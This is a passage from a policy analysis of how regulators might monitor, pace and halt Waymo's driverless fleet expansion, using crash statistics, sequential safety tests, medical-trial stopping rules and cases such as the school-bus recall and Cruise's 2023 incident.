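Outsiders can't separate the software versions using public data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examined 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. The crash reports used only three version labels, and one label covered about 99 percent of the crashes. Jang's model showed large differences between versions, but the mileage data were broken down by city, not version, so the differences may only reflect how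 much each version drove.

Regulators could ask Waymo to report common outcomes, such as injury crashes, for each software release. At its latest rate, Waymo has about nine injury crashes a month, so a release that tripled the rate would soon stand out. The company could also assign the old and new software to cars at random in the same city. That would be a randomised trial, which a comparison with human drivers cannot be. With half the fleet on each version, each group would have only four or five injury crashes a month, so the trial would catch a severe deterioration but could easily miss a small one.

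New vehicles raise a similar problem, since different sensors change the information the software receives. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* reports that on 21 November 2025 the DMV approved both new territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai. If Waymo introduced both at once and crashes rose in San Diego, it would be hard to tell whether the new streets or the new car was responsible. Trying the Ojai on familiar streets first would avoid this.

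Another company's system is more like a different drug. The maker of a generic medicine can rely on the original trials because its pill contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. A robotaxi company can't show that its software is equivalent to a rival's in this way. Waymo's results make it more plausible that a driverless car can be very safe. A newcomer can use the same benchmarks and methods, but it needs its own crash record.

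### Giving old evidence partial weight

Insurers often have to set a price for a customer with a short claims history. They combine the customer's own record with the average for similar customers, using a method called credibility weighting. For a fleet in a new city, the formula is:

Estimated rate = *Z* × (rate in the new city) + (1 − *Z*) × (rate elsewhere), where *Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

Here *w* is the amount of local evidence, and *K* is the amount at which local evidence counts as much as evidence from elsewhere. *K* is the chance variation in one unit of evidence divided by the variance of the true rates between cities. If cities differ a lot, *K* is small and the local record soon outweighs evidence from elsewhere.

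Jang applied this to Waymo's reported crashes, most of which are minor. *Z* ranged from 0.12 in Austin, where Waymo had driven 7 million miles, to 0.46 in Phoenix, where it had driven 47 million. These values imply a *K* of about 56 million miles. Austin's own rate was 10.15 crashes per million miles, but its weighted estimate was 6.12, close to the four-city average of 5.59.

These weights are uncertain because Jang estimated each city's recent mileage from its share of Waymo's total through 2025. That probably credits too many recent miles to Phoenix, an old market, and too few to Austin, a newer one. If Jang had used each city's share of the miles driven in the first half of 2026, Austin's rate would be about 5.7 and Phoenix's would rise from 2.9 to about 4.5. The cities' rates would be much closer, so *K* would be larger and evidence from elsewhere would deserve more weight.

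#### A worked example

For crash rates relative to human drivers, *w* can be the number of crashes that human drivers would have had in the new city. *K* is the average relative rate divided by the variance of that rate between cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 0.18 times the human rate. If the true relative rate varies between cities with a standard deviation of 0.06, *K* is 0.18 / 0.06², or 50 expected crashes. If cities differ more, with a standard deviation of about 0.13, *K* is about 10.

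Suppose the fleet enters a hypothetical city where human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. The fleet has 60 percent fewer crashes than human drivers there, a smaller reduction than it achieves elsewhere.

| Local miles | Expected crashes | Actual crashes | Estimated reduction, *K* = 50 | Estimated reduction, *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| 5 million | 20 | 8 | 76% | 67% |
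| 25 million | 100 | 40 | 67% | 62% |

In the second row, with *K* at 50, *Z* is 20 / 70, or 0.29. The estimated rate is 0.29 × 0.40 + 0.71 × 0.18, or about 0.24, which is a 76 percent reduction. The shrinkage formula for early results gives the same answer if the prior is 9 crashes where human drivers would have had 50. Waymo's real record has 1,024 expected injury crashes, so the regulator is giving it about a twentieth of its full weight.

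In the first row, the estimated reduction before any local driving is 82 percent whatever the value of *K*, but the uncertainty is larger when *K* is smaller. A result two standard deviations worse than average would be a 70 percent reduction with *K* at 50, but only 55 percent with *K* at 10. A regulator deciding whether to let a fleet into a city should look at this pessimistic figure.

Jang's forecasts for new cities are even less certain. The 95 percent interval is 0.14 to 8.3 reported crashes per million miles for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The central estimates, near one, are suspiciously far below the rate in any existing city, probably because Jang's formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version. That effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in almost all the crashes.

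#### When similarity helps

For now, a company should get little extra credit for arguing that its next city resembles one where it already operates. Jang built a measure of similarity from road layouts, population and human crash data, by which Boston is much like San Francisco. When Jang used it to predict results in each of Waymo's four cities from the other three, it did no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. Simulations suggested that it would take about 12 cities to detect an advantage reliably.

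The method does not work for freeways. A statistician can estimate *K* for cities from Waymo's earlier moves between them, but there are no earlier moves from streets to freeways to learn from. Jang also warns that the similarity measure may miss faults specific to automated cars, such as trouble with construction zones or emergency vehicles. California now wants Waymo to show that its cars can handle these hazards.

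### Sorting a request

A regulator can sort most requests to expand by asking four questions:

1. Does the existing record include crashes, miles and a human benchmark for these roads, speeds and weather?
2. Is the driving system the same, including its sensors and software?
3. Will the cars meet hazards that they rarely or never met before, such as snow or lane closures at 65 miles per hour?
4. When a car is confused, can it still protect people in the way it did before, for instance by stopping?

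The record covers an extension to new roads, cities or software if the system is the same and the record already includes the conditions it will face. It partly covers the extension if the system or the conditions differ only in degree, there is no major new hazard, and the same safe response is still available. A new trial is needed if there is a major new hazard, the safe response is no longer available, or the system is a different company's.

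| Request | Verdict | Evidence to use |
|---|---|---|
| More cars on streets already served | Covered for ordinary crashes | The existing record, with a separate check on fleet-wide failures |
| A new city with familiar roads and weather | Partly covered | A local benchmark and credibility weighting |
| A routine software release | Partly covered | A comparison with the previous release |
| A new vehicle on familiar streets | Partly covered | A comparison with the old vehicle |
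| A first winter with snow | New trial needed | Supervised driving in snow, then a separate record |
| Freeways | New trial needed | Tests of construction zones and police stops, then a separate record |
| Another company's cars | New trial needed | That company's own crashes and miles |

A new trial doesn't have to keep the cars off the road for years. On freeways, Waymo could start with specialists at the wheel and staged lane closures, then run a small driverless service on a few routes. The regulator should reset E to 1 and count freeway crashes and miles separately from the first day. If it added them to the record from 271 million miles on surface streets, almost any freeway record would look good.

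## Deciding when to slow or halt

A regulator who lets a fleet expand should decide at the same time when it would have to be reduced. That decision requires a separate test for harm, and medical trials often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit.

### What each mistake costs

If a committee wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give patients a useless drug for years. Patients still get usual care if the committee wrongly stops a trial for harm, though they lose a drug that might have helped them. Waiting for firmer proof of harm also lets more patients get hurt. Nobody needs that proof to reject the drug, since few doctors would prescribe one that appears to do more harm than good.

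A false alarm does more damage when a fleet has a good record, because many passengers would go back to human drivers. At the June 2026 rates, human drivers covering a month of Waymo's mileage would have about 3.5 more serious-injury-or-worse crashes than Waymo has. If human drivers replaced only the half of those miles that carry passengers, the difference would be about 1.6. A regulator should therefore want stronger evidence before halting a whole fleet than before restricting a small part of it.

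### A trial stopped for harm

In the early 1990s, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had 40 to 50 percent less heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a pill combining estrogen and progestin or to a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported the result.

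The trial set its O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for benefit and harm at different levels. A pill with no effect had a 2.5 percent chance of ever crossing the boundary for benefit and a 5 percent chance of crossing the one for harm. With five equally spaced looks at the data, crossing at the third would take a *z* of 2.63 for benefit but only 2.26 for harm. The investigators used the full 5 percent only for breast cancer, the harm that earlier studies had led them to expect. They divided it by seven for heart disease and six other outcomes, because checking many outcomes makes a false alarm more likely.

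On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up out of a planned 8.5, the data monitoring committee recommended stopping the trial. The test statistic for breast cancer, which gave more weight to later cases, had reached 3.19, crossing the stopping boundary of 2.32.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% interval) | Change per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) | 7 more |
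| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lung | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) | 5 fewer |
| Death from any cause | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) | No clear change |

The investigators had also defined a global index, which counted the first serious event each woman had. Women taking the pill had 19 more of these events a year per 10,000. That is a small added risk for any one woman, but these women were healthy and the pill was supposed to prevent disease.

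*Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007) reports that the committee saw early signs of unexpected heart problems and deliberated for several years over what to recommend. In 2000 and 2001, according to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, it had the investigators tell participants that the pill probably wouldn't protect their hearts. The trial continued because the overall balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain.

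Some critics still think people overreacted to the trial. *Progesterone from ovulatory menstrual cycles is an important cause of breast cancer* calls the increase in breast cancer small and non-significant, and says the trial "nearly abolished" hormone treatment. The ordinary confidence interval did start at 1.00, but longer follow-up gave a hazard ratio of 1.28 (interval 1.11 to 1.48), according to *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, so the alarm was probably right. The critics have a stronger case about age. The women were 63 on average and had started the pills about 12 years after menopause, so the result may not apply to women who start earlier.

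The investigators stopped only the trial of the combined pill. They continued a parallel trial of estrogen alone in women who had had hysterectomies, and the women taking estrogen eventually had 21 percent less breast cancer than those taking a placebo. Halting every hormone trial in 2002 could have prevented that finding.

### Counting harms as they happen

The Women's Health Initiative committee reviewed its data twice a year. A vaccine in general use can reach millions of people in six months, so the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink checks health records every week. Its method is the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for the log-likelihood ratio, where μ is the number of harmful events expected from a safe vaccine and *c* is the number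 that occurred:

LLR = (μ − *c*) + *c* ln(*c*/μ)

The formula applies when *c* is larger than μ, and otherwise the LLR is zero. The formula gives the logarithm of E from the always-valid test, with *r* set to the observed ratio *c*/μ. Choosing *r* from the data would normally invalidate the test, so statisticians calculate a threshold that corrects for this over a monitoring period of fixed length.

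Suppose a fleet has had 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's latest rate, and then installs new software. The regulator plans to monitor the first 10 million miles, in which it would expect 5 injury crashes at the old rate, and will not raise an alarm before the third crash. Kulldorff and Silva's threshold for a 5 percent risk of a false alarm is then 2.80.

| Miles on new software | Expected crashes (μ) | Actual crashes (*c*) | LLR |
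|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 million | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 6 million | 3 | 7 | 1.93 |
| 8 million | 4 | 9 | 2.30 |
| 10 million | 5 | 12 | 3.51 |

In the last row, the LLR is −7 + 12 × ln(2.4), or 3.51, which is above the threshold. A threshold of 2.0 would have triggered the alarm by the 8-million-mile mark. The next table shows the drawbacks of the lower threshold and the effect of monitoring for longer.

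| Monitoring period | Threshold | Risk of a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 2.80 | 5% | 51% |
| 10 million miles | 2.0 | 10% | 65% |
| 40 million miles | 3.29 | 5% | 94% |

The better threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. After 10 million miles, this fleet has had 12 injury crashes where human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had about 38. The software has probably got worse, but the cars are still much safer than human drivers. The sensible response is to go back to the old version, which barely affects passengers, so a 10 percent risk of a false alarm seems acceptable. A rule for halting the whole fleet should take μ from the human benchmark and use a stricter threshold.

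Either way, the regulator should start a new count for each software release. If it added crashes to Waymo's full record instead, the fleet could have more than 50 new serious crashes before the LLR rose above zero.

MaxSPRT accounts for repeated looks at the data but can't correct a wrong value of μ. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's developers tried their system on an older whooping cough vaccine, the vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than a newer one, the opposite of what earlier trials had found. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, attributes this to a strong trend in recorded seizure rates, most likely because data collection had improved. A fleet that starts recording minor injuries more thoroughly could set off a false alarm in the same way.

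### School buses

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the company's cars predicted what other road users would do. The software already included instructions not to obstruct buses, and after the change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

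Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin school district counted 19 violations. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were boarding or leaving buses, and on 24 November an NHTSA official asked whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's request (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*).

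Suppose the regulator had set this rule before the school year began. If a fleet illegally passes three stopped school buses in one city within 30 days, its cars must stay off school-bus routes there at pick-up and drop-off times until the company proves it has fixed the problem. One more violation by an updated car brings the restriction back.

| Date | What happened | What the rule would have done |
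|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First violation that Waymo traced to the fault | Nothing yet |
| About 1 October | Third violation in Austin, if they came at a steady rate over the same weeks as the citations | Restricted Waymo in Austin |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports | Kept the restriction |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installed its fix | Kept the restriction while Waymo tested the fix |
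| 12 January 2026 | An updated car passed a bus in Austin | Restored the restriction, if it had ended |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked | – |

The district said that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it of a fix. These five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some may have involved the old software, which Waymo did not finish replacing until 17 November. The January violation is clearer. It came almost ten months before NHTSA opened its query, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

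The January case also shows why the rule should refer to what the car does, not to the cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Waymo could fairly say that this was not the software fault it had recalled, but the danger to a child crossing the road was the same.

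### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. A driverless Cruise car then hit the pedestrian too, stopped, and moved off again with the victim underneath. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes what followed. Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the first collision, but did not show or mention that its own car had dragged the victim about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, agreed to pay $500,000, and never resumed its driverless service.

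Cruise had claimed that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. No test based on crash counts would have stopped the company over this one crash, since even a loose version of MaxSPRT should wait for about three events. But the dragging exposed a fault that was clear without any comparison to human drivers. A car that has just hit someone should not drive on until it is clear that nobody is underneath. A rule against doing so would have halted Cruise's driverless cars on the day of the crash, until the company changed how they behaved after a collision.

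The concealment justified a wider and longer halt. Crash counts are useful only if the company reports its crashes honestly, so hiding one serious fact casts doubt on everything else it has reported. Smith calls a company's trustworthiness "our best proxy" for the safety of its technology, because direct proof takes millions of miles of driving. Waymo now has much of that proof, but the proof still relies on Waymo's own reports of its mileage and many details of its crashes.

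A rule against concealment can't take effect until someone discovers the concealment. The regulator should therefore require companies to submit, within a day, the complete video and sensor data from any crash involving a serious injury, instead of letting them choose what to show. If Cruise had complied with such a requirement, the regulator would have known about the dragging by 3 October, three weeks before the suspension.

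### Halting over a violation that hurt nobody

The best argument against a halt is that the decision should depend on injuries, and a halt could cause more of them, including to children, than the violations would have. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that Waymo, when announcing the school-bus recall, cited twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. According to the recall report, the fault had caused no collisions, and the sensors for detecting people kept working as the cars drove past. Human drivers would also be a poor replacement near school buses. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

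The best argument for a halt is that a good overall injury record is weak evidence of safety in a rare situation. The districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations. By the rule of three, 25 violations without a collision can't rule out a chance of about one in eight that any given violation would hit a child. The real chance is surely much lower, but we can't estimate how much lower from the pooled record of 271 million miles, because very few of those miles involved passing a stopped school bus. Children also behave unpredictably near schools. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA. Every car uses the same software, so the company can't blame repeated violations on one bad driver.

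Both arguments are good, but the first addresses halting the whole fleet, which the Austin district never requested. Keeping the cars off the road for four hours on school days would remove about 12 percent of their driving time. Austin accounts for about 8 percent of Waymo's total miles, so a restriction there would affect roughly 1 percent of the fleet's driving. Even if human drivers replaced all of those miles, the restriction would cause about one extra serious crash every two or three years. That is a reasonable risk to accept for a few months without driverless cars passing school buses. If the violations continued, or if Waymo found the same fault in every city, extending the restriction to all of them would still do far less harm than a full halt.

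### What a halt rule must state

A halt rule needs a trigger, a defined set of cars and places it covers, a deadline for the company to act, and a description of the evidence that will end the halt. The levels below are suggestions, and a regulator should adjust them to the size of the fleet.

| Trigger | Scope | Deadline for the company | Evidence needed to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes on a new release pass an LLR of 2.0 against the old one | That release | One day to restore the old version | A cause, a tested fix and a new count |
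| Three violations of the same kind in one city within 30 days | The places and hours where they occur | Two days | Enough supervised encounters without a violation |
| One event that exposes a severe fault, such as driving on after hitting a person | Every driverless car with that software | Immediately | Independent tests of the faulty behaviour |
| The company withholds important safety evidence | All its driverless driving | Immediately | An outside audit of its past reports, and direct access to its data |
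| Serious crashes exceed the human benchmark by a preset LLR | The whole fleet | Immediately | A revised safety case, then a restart with a few cars |

A slowdown or halt should have the smallest scope that covers the danger. Waymo followed this principle when it tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy for flooded roads, and so did California when it barred the company's cars from freeways but not city streets. A narrow scope also makes it easier for a regulator to act early, because a false alarm does little damage.

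Evidence for resuming should include the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, but those months include the summer holidays, and violations lead to citations only if a camera or police officer catches them. NHTSA requested the number of encounters in December 2025 in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

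A restricted fleet can't collect that evidence in normal service. It could instead use cars with specialists at the wheel and count each time a specialist has to step in as a violation. If 60 such cars each met five stopped buses a day, they would reach 3,000 encounters in ten school days.

The regulator also needs a deadline to respond, such as 30 days after receiving the evidence. Otherwise, a temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

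## Weighing delay and sizing each expansion

Delaying a safe fleet also hurts people, because human drivers keep having crashes that the fleet would have prevented. Slotkin's argument depends on this harm, so a regulator needs an estimate of it before deciding how large each expansion should be.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared three policies for selling driverless cars to the public. The first allows sales once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other two wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures Kalra and Groves examined.

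| | Early sales | Late sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the first future, the cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035. Selling them early saves 520,000 more lives, mainly because they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner. Waiting never saved lives over the long term in any future that Kalra and Groves examined. Selling early also saved more lives over the short term in nearly all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

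Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user has to supply the growth in driving, the speed at which people adopt the cars and the rate at which the cars improve. The model then calculates the deaths, so these figures are not forecasts. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report.

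The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars need widespread use to get much safer. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do little harm if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they considered that implausible. Waymo has since come close to improving that way. It has driven 271 million rider-only miles, less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year, and already has about 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on the streets it serves. This weakens the case for releasing mediocre cars so that they can improve. It also leaves little reason to hold back Waymo on those streets, since by that measure it already meets the strictest of the three policies.

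The 10 percent policy would also be nearly impossible to apply. A fleet with 10 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers would need to drive almost 3 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that reduction.

### What a year's delay costs

Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year. If it could double its fleet a year sooner, it would drive about 200 million extra miles. If half of those replaced trips in human-driven cars, human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes over the 100 million miles replaced, and Waymo would have about 2 over the full 200 million. A year's delay would therefore result in about 19 more serious crashes. That number falls to about 4 if the human benchmark is twice the true rate and Waymo's real reduction is 70 percent.

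That is a real loss, but far smaller than the numbers in RAND's report, which depend on driverless cars eventually doing most of the driving. If a delay pushes all later growth back by a year, the total loss is roughly one year's benefit at full scale. For example, if driverless cars eventually took over a tenth of American driving and halved the deaths on those miles, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. Starting a year later would mean about 2,000 more deaths, most of them long after the decision.

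A lot depends on whether a delay postpones everything that follows. A five-year state ban on driverless cars probably would, but a three-month review probably wouldn't, because a company can keep building cars, mapping streets and training staff during the review.

### Objections to the cost of waiting

#### Replacing human drivers

A robotaxi prevents crashes only if it replaces a more dangerous trip. The New Republic points out that the three American robotaxi companies had fewer than 4,000 cars between them, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. It cites a forecast that driverless vehicles will make up 0.5 percent of the American light-vehicle market in 2035. Counting cars understates robotaxis' share of driving, since each of Waymo's drives four or five times as far in a year as an average vehicle, but RAND's 80 percent still looks very distant.

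David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, shares Barnard's worry that cheap robotaxis will create new trips. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives the example of a world where driverless cars are 20 percent safer but total driving grows by 30 percent. Crashes would then rise by 4 percent, because 0.8 × 1.3 is 1.04. Philip Koopman thinks road deaths should be counted per person, not per mile, and told Zipper that civilised countries do so.

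Zipper's calculation assumes that driverless cars do all the driving. For a fleet of any size, we can compare the human-driven miles it replaces with the miles it adds, including those it drives empty. If the fleet's crash rate is *r* times the human rate, each replaced mile removes 1 − *r* of a human mile's risk and each added mile contributes *r*. The benefit disappears when the fleet adds (1 − *r*)/*r* miles for every mile it replaces.

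| Fleet's crash rate, compared with human drivers | Added miles per replaced mile that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% lower | 0.11 |
| 20% lower | 0.25 |
| 50% lower | 1 |
| 70% lower | 2.3 |
| 95% lower | 19 |

In California, Waymo drives almost one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. At that ratio, a robotaxi fleet would need to halve the human crash rate per mile to have no more crashes than the drivers it replaced, though an empty car has no occupants to injure. A fleet only 10 percent safer per mile would have about 80 percent more crashes. RAND's permissive policy was meant for cars that people buy, and it would be a bad rule for taxis. Zipper's objection is therefore serious for a fleet with a mediocre safety record, but weak for Waymo unless many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus.

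#### Whether there are lives to save

Zipper also doubts that anyone has shown robotaxis to be safer. In the article, Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven by then by its two fatal crashes. The result, 63.5 million miles per fatal crash, is worse than the 80 million miles Americans drive per road death.

*We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply in The Argument by a writer whose wife works at Google, points out that this compares deaths per mile with crashed vehicles per mile. If we count crashed vehicles for both, human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, so Waymo does slightly better. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths where human drivers would have had about 1.6.

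The reply is right about the arithmetic, and all sides accept that two deaths are too few to settle anything. But the reply is also right that Zipper extends the uncertainty about deaths to crashes in general, where the evidence is strong.

#### Cheaper ways to save lives

Zipper would rather governments limit the size of SUVs, install speed cameras, build roundabouts and protected bike lanes, and require technology that stops drivers from speeding. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, without having robotaxis. Officials might also use the promise of driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular measures like these.

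The Argument answers that cost-effectiveness is a question about public spending, and that taxpayers pay nothing for Waymo. A city only has to not ban it. In practice the public does pay something. Koopman's examples in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* include a police officer who had to get into a Waymo and move it away from a grass fire. These costs are small compared with those of serious crashes, and the company could repay them. Zipper's objection is a good argument against subsidising robotaxis, but it gives a city no reason to keep them out, since the city can allow them and still build roundabouts.

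#### A disaster that sets everything back

According to Consumer Watchdog, Groves warned that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years" if the public wasn't ready for deaths. Kalra thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between allowing cars that are just better than average and waiting for cars that are nearly perfect.

If moving faster brings the benefits forward by one year, and a backlash would delay them by 20, then moving faster is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a backlash by less than roughly 5 percentage points. Cruise's collapse suggests that one company's scandal need not stop the others, as Waymo has driven most of its miles since then. But Cruise injured one person, and a fault that killed dozens in a day could cause a delay at least as long as the one that followed RotaShield's withdrawal.

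### Gathering events and then continuing to watch

Medical researchers have had a similar argument about acting early. Mueller, Montori and colleagues (2007), in *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit*, accept that investigators may feel obliged to stop a trial for the sake of its participants. But they argue that stopping early can also be unethical, because it can exaggerate a treatment's benefit. That is bad science, and doctors who rely on the result may give later patients a treatment whose harms outweigh its real benefit.

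They propose that researchers wait for a large number of outcome events before they consider stopping, and then keep recruiting to see whether the good results continue. Continued recruitment is hard to accept in a trial, because every new control patient goes without a treatment that seems to work.

A fleet can follow the proposal without that drawback, because expanding the fleet doesn't end the comparison with human drivers. Waymo has had too few serious crashes to count as a large number of events, but its 183 injury crashes, against 1,024 expected, are enough to start with. The regulator can then treat the miles after each expansion as a new test.

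### Why expansion is easier to correct

A trial committee usually has to choose between continuing and stopping, whereas a regulator can let a fleet grow by any amount. A larger fleet produces evidence about ordinary crashes faster. If Waymo doubled its fleet, it would drive as many miles in six months as the old fleet drove in a year, though it would learn no faster about fleet-wide failures.

Officials and companies can also reverse an expansion. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 but continued the rest of its service, and it resumed freeway driving after about six weeks, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*.

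The service becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. A passenger may have sold a car, a city may have cut a night bus, and taxi drivers may have found other work. If the fleet then has to stop, some people can't get to work or a hospital appointment, and they will press officials to bring it back before the company has fixed the fault. It makes sense to practise withdrawing the cars while the fleet is small, and to keep the alternatives running until the fleet has passed several reviews.

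### How large a step

After *n* miles without a catastrophe, such as a single crash that kills ten people, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3*m*/*n* expected catastrophes over the next *m* miles.

| Growth in total miles | Next miles (*m*) | Expected catastrophes at the bound | Initial confidence needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a tenth | 0.1*n* | 0.3 | 29% |
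| Doubling | *n* | 3 | 82% |
| Tenfold | 9*n* | 27 | 93% |

The third column is a worst case that the record can't exclude, and the real number may well be zero. A rule based on this column alone would stop almost any fleet. To keep the figure below 0.1, Waymo would have to halt for a review after about 9 million miles, which its current fleet covers in roughly two weeks.

The last column adds the safety case, using the method of Bishop and colleagues described earlier. It shows how confident an assessor must have been from the start that the cars have no fault that could cause such a catastrophe.

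The size of the fleet also determines how soon the regulator has to look again. The next table starts from Waymo's 271 million miles.

| Fleet | Time to add a tenth to the record | Time to double the record |
|---|---|---|
| Current size | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| Twice as large | 3.5 weeks | 8 months |
| Ten times as large | 5 days | 7 weeks |

A regulator can review a doubled fleet every month or so. It would need to review a tenfold fleet every five days to keep the same limit, and a police report can easily take longer than that to arrive. A smaller expansion reduces the number of miles the fleet drives before someone examines the results, though it doesn't make any mile safer.

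Doubling also allows fast growth. Four doublings at three-month intervals would make a fleet 16 times larger in a year. Waymo drove about 46 million miles in the first half of 2025 and 101 million in the first half of 2026, so a limit of one doubling every six months would not have slowed its growth.

#### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that catastrophes happen independently and at a constant rate per mile, that someone would have noticed and reported any that occurred, and that the new miles resemble the old ones. New roads or weather break the last assumption, so the company has to start counting again for those conditions.

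The assumption of a constant rate can fail as a fleet grows, even on familiar streets. Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of oddities into real problems. Some of these are rare events that happen more often because there are more cars, and the rule already allows for them. Others arise because the cars share limited resources. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent requests about dark traffic lights to remote staff faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars stopped at intersections. Nobody was hurt, but a fleet twice as large with the same staff would have had a much longer queue of requests.

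The risk of a fleet-wide fault depends on months in operation rather than miles driven, so doubling the fleet doesn't change the chance of a failure in any month. But it may double the number of people a failure harms. Tenfold growth could multiply that number by ten, which is another reason to prefer doubling.

### Who should decide

#### The company

At present, Waymo largely sets its own pace. Its safety case has to show that the cars are ready before they enter a new place, and Trent Victor, its director of safety research, told Zipper that every major software update goes through simulation, road testing and a readiness review. A Waymo vice president also said, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that systems in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale.

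Waymo knows more about its cars than anyone else and can act within hours, but it also gains from expanding. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry and regulators to adopt favor Waymo because of its head start. A company should have to present a safety case before expanding, but it shouldn't be the only one to judge that case.

#### Regulators

California has the most developed system. Under rules adopted in April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets the minimum at 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars. That distance is a check that the system basically works. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about an 83 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles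 without an injury crash.

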